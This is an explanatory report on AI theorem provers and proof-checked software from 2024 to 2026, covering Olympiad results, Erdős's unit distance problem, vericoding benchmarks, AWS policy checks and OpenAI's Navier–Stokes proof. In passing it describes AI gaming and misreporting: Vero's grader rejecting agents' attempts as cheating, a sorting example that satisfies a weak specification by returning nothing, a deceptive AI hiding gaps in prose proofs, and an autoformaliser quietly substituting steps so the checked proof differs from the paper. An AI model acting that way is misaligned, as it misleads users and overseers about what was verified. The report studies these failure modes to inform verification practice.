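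Experts formalised the five non-geometry problems by hand for AlphaProof as soon as the organisers released them. Hubert and colleagues had agreed this with the judges, who were mainly interested in whether the system could solve a formal problem. Hubert and colleagues compare it to giving contestants the problems in their native language. One of the combinatorics problems was so awkward to express formally that the experts failed to do so on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised three problems, the same three that AlphaProof solved from the experts' versions.

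Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions that satisfy this condition". For each of these, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model suggested 500 answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to one problem and 98 per cent for another, but only 7 per cent for the hardest. A person still has to check the answer that remains, because Lean would also accept a proof that the functions satisfying the condition are exactly "the functions that satisfy the condition", which doesn't answer the question. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, examined AlphaProof's proofs and gave them full marks.

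AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof took two to three days over each of its three. During that time it generated hundreds of thousands of variations on the problem, some of them simpler and some more general, and trained itself on those. Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit of extra computing on 258 older Olympiad problems and 189 from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates:

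| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with training on variations | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with training on variations | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first and solves at most about twice as many problems. AlphaProof returns nothing when its search fails, so extra computing produces more answers but does not affect how trustworthy they are.

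Lean-checked proofs still depend on the formal statements, and experts make mistakes in those too. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F, the collection of problems that Ammann had cited as evidence of progress. Some of its statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with the intended problem.

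### Aristotle in 2025

Within a year, Harmonic's Aristotle beat AlphaProof's score by solving five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Harmonic says ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached the same standard in Lean. Harmonic's staff translated the problems into Lean by hand, but Aristotle formalised everything else itself.

Aristotle uses more ordinary language than AlphaProof does. It first writes an informal proof and breaks it into lemmas, small intermediate claims that each have a short proof. It then translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages. Next it searches for proofs of the lemmas and then of the theorem, guided by a model with over 200 billion parameters. If the theorem is still unproved, Aristotle keeps the lemmas that worked, writes new ones and tries again. In large runs it also retrains on its own attempts between rounds.

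Automatic translation is much less risky for lemmas than for the problem itself. If Aristotle mistranslates a lemma, it may fail to prove the lemma or prove one that doesn't help. Neither outcome can make Lean accept a false theorem, because the final proof still has to establish the statement Harmonic's staff wrote. The staff therefore had to get only six statements right, however many lemmas the proofs used.

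Formalisation also led Aristotle to repair an error in its own reasoning. One informal proof claimed that an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers would become strictly decreasing, and that this was possible only if the sequence eventually became constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant. The proof used "decreasing" for sequences that always fall, sequences that never rise and sequences that fall at some point. Lean defines each separately, so Aristotle had to fill the gaps before the proof could pass. A person reading quickly might well have missed the error.

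Having to prove a result in Lean can also affect which proof a system finds. The first problem was about lines through a triangular pattern of points, and people typically used the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture but tedious to prove in Lean, and Aristotle found a more algebraic argument about rearrangements.

In another test, Harmonic gave Aristotle exercises from a Lean-based analysis textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. Four were false as written, and Aristotle supplied a counterexample to each. Lean's kernel could not have flagged these errors because it only checks proofs. A prover that also tries to disprove statements can catch a faulty formal statement if it is false, but not if it is true and just isn't what the author meant.

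### Gold medals without formal proof

Two other systems reached the gold standard at the same Olympiad without Lean. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the researcher Alexander Wei, who says an experimental OpenAI model did the same without tools or internet access. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that only 26 of the 630 students did better.

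| System | Problems solved | Who formalised the problems | Who or what checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 4 of 6 | Experts, by hand | Lean for AlphaProof's three, and two mathematicians |
| Aristotle, 2025 | 5 of 6 | Harmonic's staff, by hand | Lean |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 5 of 6 | Nobody | The Olympiad's own graders |
| OpenAI's model, 2025 | 5 of 6 | Nobody | Three former medallists, who had to agree |

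About two months before the Olympiad, the organisers invited OpenAI to take part in a Lean version. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in ordinary language. Its researcher Noam Brown explained this in remarks that Willison (2025) reproduces in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a post named after DeepMind's.

An AI did not need formal proof to be good at competition mathematics. All three of the 2025 systems in the table solved the same five problems, and the two that wrote prose didn't need anyone to translate the questions into Lean. Such a system can also be trained without Lean. Brown credited OpenAI's result to new techniques that make language models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks".

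The stronger argument for formal proof is that it makes answers easier to accept. Brown said Olympiad proofs take experts hours to grade. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so checking a prose proof may take as long as finding one. Harmonic says that verifying a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard as creating it. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain, unless a program can check the proof.

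People could grade the prose proofs because there were only five from each system, on problems whose solutions were already known. The graders also had no particular reason to expect deception. A deceptive AI could hide a gap where a tired reader would miss it, whereas Lean checks every step. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed Gemini's answers were correct but did not validate the system that produced them. A formal proof doesn't validate the system that produced it either.

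### Erdős's unit distance problem

By 2026 researchers were using provers in their own work. In *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), on a fast way to multiply large numbers, people wrote the Lean statements and Aristotle filled in many of the proofs without changing the rest of the code. Users could also call Aristotle from their own programs, as *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) does for a well-known Olympiad problem from 2009.

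For the most famous open problem that an AI solved in the first half of 2026, the system wrote its solution in prose. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs of points, among *n* points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart give 8 such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid. A large square grid of *n* points with the same spacing gives about 2*n* pairs.

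A finer grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart in one direction, or three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid then has 12 others at distance one instead of 4, and a large grid has about 6*n* such pairs. Erdős adjusted the spacing as the grid grew and reached *n* raised to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. This exponent falls towards 1 extremely slowly as *n* increases. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must fall towards 1 for every arrangement of points.

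On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. The model's proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many values of *n* for which some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs. The proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton University showed that 0.014 works.

No single drawing could have refuted the conjecture, because it concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit. If *C* were 1, for example, the old exponent would fall below 1.014 only when *n* had more than 10³⁰ digits. The new proof replaces the square grid with points derived from more complicated number systems, and uses algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. The proof came from a general-purpose model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems.

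A group of outside mathematicians, rather than Lean, checked the proof before OpenAI announced it. They also wrote a companion paper explaining the argument. OpenAI had asked them to do this, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, but it also published the proof, so anyone else with the necessary training could check it. The newsletter Understanding AI later described the result as the start of an extraordinary half-year for mathematics, which included OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem that autumn.

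By July 2026, the GitHub user plby had followed up with a Lean proof of the counterexample in *Erdos90*. Readers still have to decide whether its formal statement contradicts Erdős's conjecture, but they can do so without following the number theory in the proof, because the statement involves only points, distances and powers.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who contributed to the companion paper, asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about discrete geometry. He answered with "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory has much more to offer the subject than anyone had suspected. Several of the experts told Scientific American that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample. Most of the value Bloom described is in the proof. Mathematicians could have learned from Alice's one-bit box that Erdős was wrong, but the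 box would have burned everything else, including the connection with number theory.

### Formalising proofs that people have already written

When an AI writes a long proof in prose, another AI can translate it into Lean. LeanMarathon, a system built to do this, starts with the source of a mathematical paper and the statements to be proved. *LeanMarathon* (2026) compares the system with Aristotle on two papers, one on a problem of Erdős and Ronald Graham and the other on problem 1196 in a numbered list of Erdős's questions.

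LeanMarathon finished both papers, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines of Lean. Aristotle worked on the first for 40 hours and produced 751 lines with two gaps, described in its report as the paper's deepest mathematical content. It spent 24 hours on the second and returned 24 lines. LeanMarathon's developers made the comparison using long papers, which they had designed it to handle, so it is weak evidence about the two systems in general. It does show that a system capable of an Olympiad gold medal can still fail to formalise a known proof. An earlier version of LeanMarathon had also stalled, after 12,910 lines with 26 gaps.

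According to Aristotle's report on problem 1196, a company called Math Inc. had already formalised the published proof, which suggested that the task usually requires a dedicated team. Aristotle's 24-line file contained one theorem, whose entire proof was `sorry`, the Lean placeholder for a missing proof. In prose, a reader might not notice that an argument is unfinished.

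## Proof-checked software and business answers, 2024 to 2026

Much of the criticism of proof oracles would still apply to a perfect prover, because most people have no mathematical conjectures to settle. But many people need software that works. According to de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Google and Microsoft report that AI writes 25 to 30 per cent of their new code. People cannot review code as fast as AI produces it, and some developers now ask the AI for a proof along with the program. This revives proof-carrying code, except that an AI writes the code and the requirements can go well beyond memory safety.

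### A sorting program that returns nothing

Tegmark calls the practice "vericoding" in *Provably Safe AI*. People write the specification and an AI supplies the program and the proof, as he and Omohundro had proposed.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than one that comes after it. An AI could return this:

```
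def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a program that takes any list of natural numbers and returns the empty list. The theorem claims that the output is always in order, and the proof cites a library fact that the empty list is in order. Lean accepts this, and rightly, because the customer forgot to say that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. Some obvious repairs also fail:

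| What the specification requires | A wrong output it allows for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order and contains the numbers that occur in the input, and no others | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each number as often as the input does | None, since only 1, 3, 3 qualifies |

To meet the last specification, the AI has to write a real sorting program. The program might take the numbers one at a time and insert each into a list, just before the first number that is at least as large. The AI would then prove two lemmas, that inserting a number keeps an ordered list in order and that it adds one copy of that number and changes nothing else. The theorem follows by induction, because the program sorts the empty list correctly and, if it sorts some list correctly, it also sorts that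 list with one more number added. If a step fails, the AI can change either the proof or the program.

Even this specification does not limit running time. A program that tries every order until it finds the right one would pass, although 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

### Writing the program and proof, or writing the specification

Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scores programs, specifications and proofs separately. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI a description in ordinary language. The AI must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people, then write a program and prove that it meets the human-written specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) supplies the specifications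 and requires only programs and proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does the same with whole projects, in which a change to one file can break proofs in another.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Who wrote the specifications | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, May 2025 | 189 short Lean programs | People, who also corrected some machine translations | Correct programs 72.6%, specifications 52.3%, proofs 4.9% (OpenAI's o3, one attempt) |
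| CLEVER, May 2025 | 161 short Lean programs | People | 1 of 161 at first, 59 of 161 a year later |
| Vericoding, September 2025 | 12,504 in three languages | Mostly language models, working from older benchmarks, code and documentation | Dafny 67.5%, Verus 30.9%, Lean 17.9% (best single model for each) |
| Vero, August 2026 | 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications | Language models drafted or translated them, and people reviewed every one | 27 of 43 projects (GPT-5.5) |

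In 2025, AI models were weakest at writing proofs. On VERINA, OpenAI's o3 model wrote ten times as many acceptable specifications as proofs. Even with 64 rounds of correction using Lean's error messages, the best proof rate was only 20.1 per cent.

The differences between languages partly reflect how much of the proof the AI has to write. Dafny is a language built for verification, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Both use automatic solvers that fill in many of the steps, so the AI mainly supplies hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the AI has to guide the proof. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics, and their test returned Lean's feedback only about five times per task.

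The headline figures are higher than those in the table, at 82 per cent for Dafny, 44 for Verus and 27 for Lean, because they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. This is reasonable with a proof checker, because the user can run all nine models and keep whichever proof passes. It would be misleading for ordinary chatbots, since a user with nine different answers may not know which is right. An older benchmark, which asks only for proofs of existing Dafny programs, has a reported rise from 68 to 96 per cent in little more than a year, but this compares one model with several together. The best single model reached 89 per cent.

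In a sample of successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, roughly a quarter passed the checker but proved something other than what the original task required. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations.

### When half the specifications are wrong

A year after CLEVER appeared, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used it to test AI agents that could edit files, search Mathlib and run Lean repeatedly. The best agent solved 59 of the 161 problems, compared with one in the original tests. The newer agents also had more time and better tools, so not all the improvement came from the models.

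Faults in the human-written specifications caused much of the remaining gap. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. One common mistake was to write "and" where the logic needs "if". For example, a specification might be meant to require that if a list is not empty, the program returns its largest number. If it instead requires that the list is not empty *and* the program returns its largest number, no program can meet it, because the input may be an empty list. Other specifications were based on a misreading of the task or left out a requirement.

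Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of these faults. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 produced verified programs for 34 of the faulty specifications, often because the fault had weakened the requirement. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed many more. If an AI cannot prove that they are equivalent, somebody can look for an input on which they differ. This comparison is also useful outside benchmarks, but it fails if both specifications contain the same mistake. It can also fail when no program can satisfy either specification, because the two may then count as equivalent.

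In 13 cases, the description allowed two sensible readings, usually about unusual inputs, and the AI chose a different one from the human author. Neither specification was wrong, and only the customer could say which reading was right. Two other problems were infeasible because they depended on unsolved conjectures in number theory.

When the agents could work from their own specifications, the best agent produced a defensible specification and a verified program for 151 of 157 feasible problems. The agents judged which specifications were defensible, although Sosso and colleagues inspected the best agent's reasoning. These results suggest that AI can write good specifications for short functions with clear descriptions. They are much weaker evidence that it can do so for large systems whose owners have never decided what should happen in every case.

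Vero is closer to ordinary software. With 90 minutes per project, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting completed 27 of the 43 projects and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, while every system tested failed to complete the same ten projects. GPT-5.5 proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues count only complete projects because any unproved specification may hide a bug. Proving the hardest specifications required shared lemmas about how the whole project behaves, which the agents often failed to find. The grader also rejected some of GPT-5.5's attempts as cheating.

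In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. This made the proofs easier, and the agents completed all 250, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. The agents did nothing wrong, since the specifications did not require efficiency. But a customer who needed a fast program would have received a slower one, with a proof that it met the specifications.

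Vero also lets an AI prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that a set of specifications is contradictory. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Like Aristotle's counterexamples, however, they cannot detect a specification that a program can satisfy but that doesn't describe what people wanted.

### Verified software outside the benchmarks

Early in 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. According to de Moura, the Lean version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and decompressing it always restores the original. The size limit came from the way Claude built the proof, and de Moura expected a human engineer would have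 removed it. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and needed little human guidance.

This is a real guarantee about a useful program, but the theorem would also hold for two programs that left the data unchanged. It therefore does not show that the library makes files smaller or can exchange them with other zlib programs, so users still need the tests for that.

The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, later fuzzed the verified library, running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Bowne and Spindler (2026) report in *Formally Verified Code* that 105 million runs found two bugs, both outside the verified code. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. The result supports the use of proof, since so many runs found nothing wrong in the part it covered. It also illustrates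 Omohundro's earlier worry about the software that a proof relies on.

Security software also suits proof checking, because published standards already describe much of what it should do. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify such software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. The software included cryptography and TLS 1.3, a protocol that protects web traffic.

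Translation avoids most of the specification problem, because the original defines what is correct. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements from Rocq to Lean, both proof checkers, using specifications that a program generated. The company says AI models completed 97 per cent on their own. Its staff did six of the hardest by hand in about two working days, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimates that the whole job would have taken people about 2.75 person-years.

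In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) let AI agents choose the specifications as well. The agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems means little, because an agent that chooses its own specifications can choose ones that are easy to prove. The bugs are better evidence, since an engineer can confirm them without trusting the agent's specifications.

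In April 2026, the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean organisation announced Signal Shot, the most ambitious of these projects. It aims to verify both the Signal protocol, which protects the messages of more than 100 million people (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026), and the Rust code that implements it. The Beneficial AI Foundation (2026) plans to verify the abstract protocol and the individual functions separately, and then connect them. The connection matters because a secure protocol doesn't protect users if the code implements a different one. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, describes the project as a challenge to the community, so the announcement is evidence of interest rather than results.

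### Checking a chatbot against company policy

Companies also want chatbots to answer customers and employees accurately, and few such answers come with a formal specification. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tries to create one. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it works like this:

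1. A company uploads a document, such as its policy on parental leave. Language models turn the document into logical rules and a list of variables.
2. Staff review the rules, test them on sample questions and correct any mistakes.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the conversation into values for the variables.
4. The service uses formal logic to check those values against the rules, and reports whether the answer follows from them, contradicts them or leaves something out.

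Suppose the policy grants leave to full-time employees after 12 months. The rule might be that *eligible* is true exactly when *full-time* is true and *months* is at least 12. If the chatbot tells a full-time employee with eight months' service that she qualifies, the service can prove that the answer contradicts the rule. If she has worked for two periods of eight months with a break between them, somebody has to decide whether *months* is 8 or 16, and a wrong choice may lead to a wrong answer even though the logic is correct.

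AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". "Up to" suggests a best case. A checker that approved every answer would recognise all the correct ones, so the figure is not the probability that an approved answer is true. A customer also needs to know how many wrong answers get through.

AWS qualifies the headline in its documentation. A result of "valid" covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, the service might approve the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also doesn't protect against malicious instructions hidden in its input. It reports problems without blocking the answer, so the customer's software has to decide what to do next, whereas Christiano's filter would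 have released nothing without a proof.

A more basic difference is that in the proof-oracle schemes, people choose the formal statement before they see the proof, while in the AWS service a language model writes a new one from every conversation. Usually nobody will read that statement. The logical check is rigorous, but it depends on an untrusted translation each time.

People can at least review the policy itself, and better tools seem to help. AWS now links each extracted rule to the passage it came from (*Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), Vatsa, Hall and Eiers note that administrators often cannot tell whether the rules that control who can use a cloud system allow exactly what they intended. When people were tested on reviewing policy changes, a tool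 that describes the permitted requests in readable form raised their accuracy on the hardest part from 39 to 93 per cent.

The same kind of check could stop an AI agent from taking an action that breaks a rule. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, argues that software should run an agent's action only after proving that it is safe. *LeanGuard* (2026) describes a research system that checks each proposed action against a human-reviewed policy, trusted records and the agent's earlier actions. For example, it could refuse a refund that no manager had approved, though its guarantee would depend on the record of approvals being genuine. The system resembles ARIA's gatekeeper but does not need a model of the physical world.

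### Cheap proofs and missing specifications

The case for expecting verification to become routine is mainly economic. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. Kleppmann argues that AI will make proofs far cheaper and also more necessary, because people would rather not review so much machine-written code.

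Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will then move to the specification, but says that writing one is much easier than writing the proof by hand. De Moura agrees that specification will become the central skill in engineering. As a shortcut, he suggests writing a simple, slow program that is obviously correct and having the AI prove that a fast program always gives the same results. In the sorting example, the slow program could be the one that tries every order. This works well when somebody can write the simple program, but for software such as a web browser, a slow version is not much easier to define than a fast one.

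The engineering company Galois, which has spent years verifying software for clients, doubts that most systems have a specification they could be proved to meet. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* distinguishes tasks that are expensive from tasks that nobody knows how to do. With enough money, people could verify a widely used compiler, because they can say what it should do, but nobody can say precisely what a web browser should do. Clients who claim to have a specification may produce two slides or 7,000 pages of prose. When engineers find that the system contradicts the specification, the client may reply that this doesn't matter, or that the rule changed six months ago.

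Galois' strongest example is PDF, a document format with an official standard and many programs that read it. Many real PDF files break the standard, and each program repairs them in its own way, because users blame the program when a file won't open. Galois spent several years on a formal specification, but it didn't match existing programs or settle how they should behave. More powerful AI would not have removed the disagreement because, as Galois argues, AI can't tell people what to want.

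This is close to Bob's objection that stating the theorem is harder than proving it, and it comes from a company that would profit if verification were easy to sell. The projects of 2026 partly support it. Galois lists compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels as the easiest systems to specify, and most of the successes involve software of this kind. But a specification can be useful without being complete. We can require that a browser never write outside its own memory without defining everything else it should do, and the Rust language already enforces a similar rule on ordinary programs. The bugs in the drone's autopilot were also found without a complete specification of how a drone should fly.

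Some disputes about specifications are political, and a proof checker cannot settle them. De Moura points out that a specification for a medical device or a voting system contains value judgements. Writing these down lets other people inspect and challenge them.

### How far the practice has spread

Interest in Lean has grown quickly. De Moura counted over 200,000 users and 8,000 code repositories in February 2026. By June there were over 250,000 installations and 9,000 repositories that depended on Lean, according to the project's own presentation, Lean (2026). These figures include mathematicians, students and people who tried the software once, so they do not measure how much working software has a proof.

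De Moura's industrial examples are more relevant. AWS has verified Cedar, its system for deciding who may do what, and Microsoft is using Lean to verify its cryptographic library SymCrypt. Both are security-critical components built by very large companies that can afford specialists. Bursuc and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal verification still covered only a tiny fraction of software, and Kleppmann found it uncommon even in medical devices and aircraft. AI had not removed the need for experts either. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude completed many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project.

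The evidence suggests that proof has become affordable for more small, well-defined components. It does not yet show that ordinary developers demand proofs, or that companies will pay to write specifications for the rest of their software. It only partly supports the critics of proof oracles. People outside mathematics do have valuable questions that a proof can settle, such as whether a program ever corrupts a file, but they must first decide exactly what the program should do.

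## From Navier–Stokes to Yang–Mills: Lean proofs few people can read, September to November 2026

Famous mathematical problems usually come with a complete specification, which most software lacks. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute published official statements of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI systems had solved one of them and part of another. Few people could follow the papers, and experts who accepted the results did so mainly because Lean had checked the proofs.

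OpenAI had already published this way in August, when it released a 249-page manuscript with solutions to ten long-standing problems. According to Quartz, the manuscript came with Lean proofs of all ten, and none contained a `sorry`.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to a fluid, modeled as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a speed starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, at time *t* it is 1/(1 − *t*). It reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. In a real fluid, viscosity works against this by smoothing out differences in speed.

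On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth outside force. A vortex spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner, and its speed increases without limit as it shrinks. Its energy still stays finite. If the speed in a region doubles whenever the region's width halves, the energy per unit volume quadruples but the volume falls to an eighth, so the total energy halves.

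The force has to be smooth because an infinite force could obviously produce an infinite speed. In OpenAI's construction, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous but almost cancel, so the force only has to supply the small, smooth remainder.

The official problem offers the prize for proving any one of four statements. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, for some starting motion and some smooth force, it does not. OpenAI proved C and D, which settles the problem as written. But A and C could both be true, so whether a fluid can break down without an outside force remains open. Scientific American calls the force an "often-overlooked piece" of the problem and reports that two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had realised that the force alone might be enough to make the equations break down.

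### Eighty-eight hours of search and seventeen of formalisation

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had followed the same approach with the help of AI. In August they proved that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down under an outside force, and checked the proof in Lean. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. It later acknowledged that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that Buckmaster suspects OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. The company denies using the pair's prompts or proofs.

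OpenAI says some groups of AI agents looked for a proof that fluids stay smooth while others looked for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents first showed, in about 50 hours, that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent one another 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to formalise the proof and check it in Lean.

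The formalisation impressed the blogger John D. Cook more than the search did. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) started from a 2005 rule of thumb that a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours to formalise by hand, and supposed that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken 132,800 hours to formalise by hand, or about 66 years of full-time work. Cook concluded that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude.

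This compares a person's working hours with the elapsed time of a system that can run many agents at once. One of Cook's readers estimated the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, roughly the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. On that guess, the saving is closer to tenfold. Neither estimate is reliable, but even the smaller saving changes what a company can do, because few employers could wait decades for a formal proof.

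### Acceptance before reading

When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, a group of mathematicians read the proof before the company announced it. For Navier–Stokes, people accepted the result first and tried to read the proof afterwards. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* presented the Lean version as the most important part of the release, because anyone can run it without trusting the company on the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result.

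Two weeks later, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the Lean code had compiled as expected, so the community seemed to agree that the proof was correct. He also said the paper was "not written for humans". It did not explain which parts were important, which were routine or how the ideas fitted together.

Official bodies were more cautious. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone but said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". The Clay Institute's rules make no exception for machine-checked proofs, so a Lean file in a public repository is not enough to win the prize. As TVP World explains, a solution must appear in an approved academic outlet and then withstand a waiting period, which the rules set at two years or more. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

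### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

In early October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that Lean had not checked the argument in OpenAI's paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that people use "autoformalisation" for two tasks. An AI may translate a written argument faithfully, step by step, or it may use the argument as a guide while it looks for any proof that Lean will accept. If developers require only that Lean accept the proof, the AI can replace a step that doesn't work with one that does.

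The team demonstrated this with a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but when *x* is 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who knew only that the Lean version compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

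Bastounis and colleagues found similar changes in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper solves an equation for an unknown periodic function of two variables, given another such function, *F*. According to the paper, bounds on the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4 are enough to bound those of the solution up to order *m*. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds up to order *m* + 5.

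The difference comes from how each version adds up the solution's waves. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave of frequency *k* by a factor of about *k*. Four extra derivatives of *F* limit the wave's initial size to about 1/*k*⁴, so its final size is at most about 1/*k*³. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near *k* grows in proportion to *k*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a final size of about 1/*k*⁴, which requires a fifth derivative. Four should be enough by this reasoning, but Lean has only checked a proof that assumes five.

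The other mismatch is in the paper's proof that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds an effect of pressure using only how much the two solutions' velocities differ in some region. The bound in the Lean version also depends on how sharply that difference varies from point to point, and it is proved by another method. The paper's inequality does not follow from the one in the code.

The theorem can still hold, because Lean accepted the whole proof with the weaker estimates in the code. Lean did not check the stronger estimates in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues say that somebody has to check those in the usual way, but they don't claim that any are wrong. They give only two examples from the Navier–Stokes proof because comparing the two versions by hand is slow, and they expect there are more.

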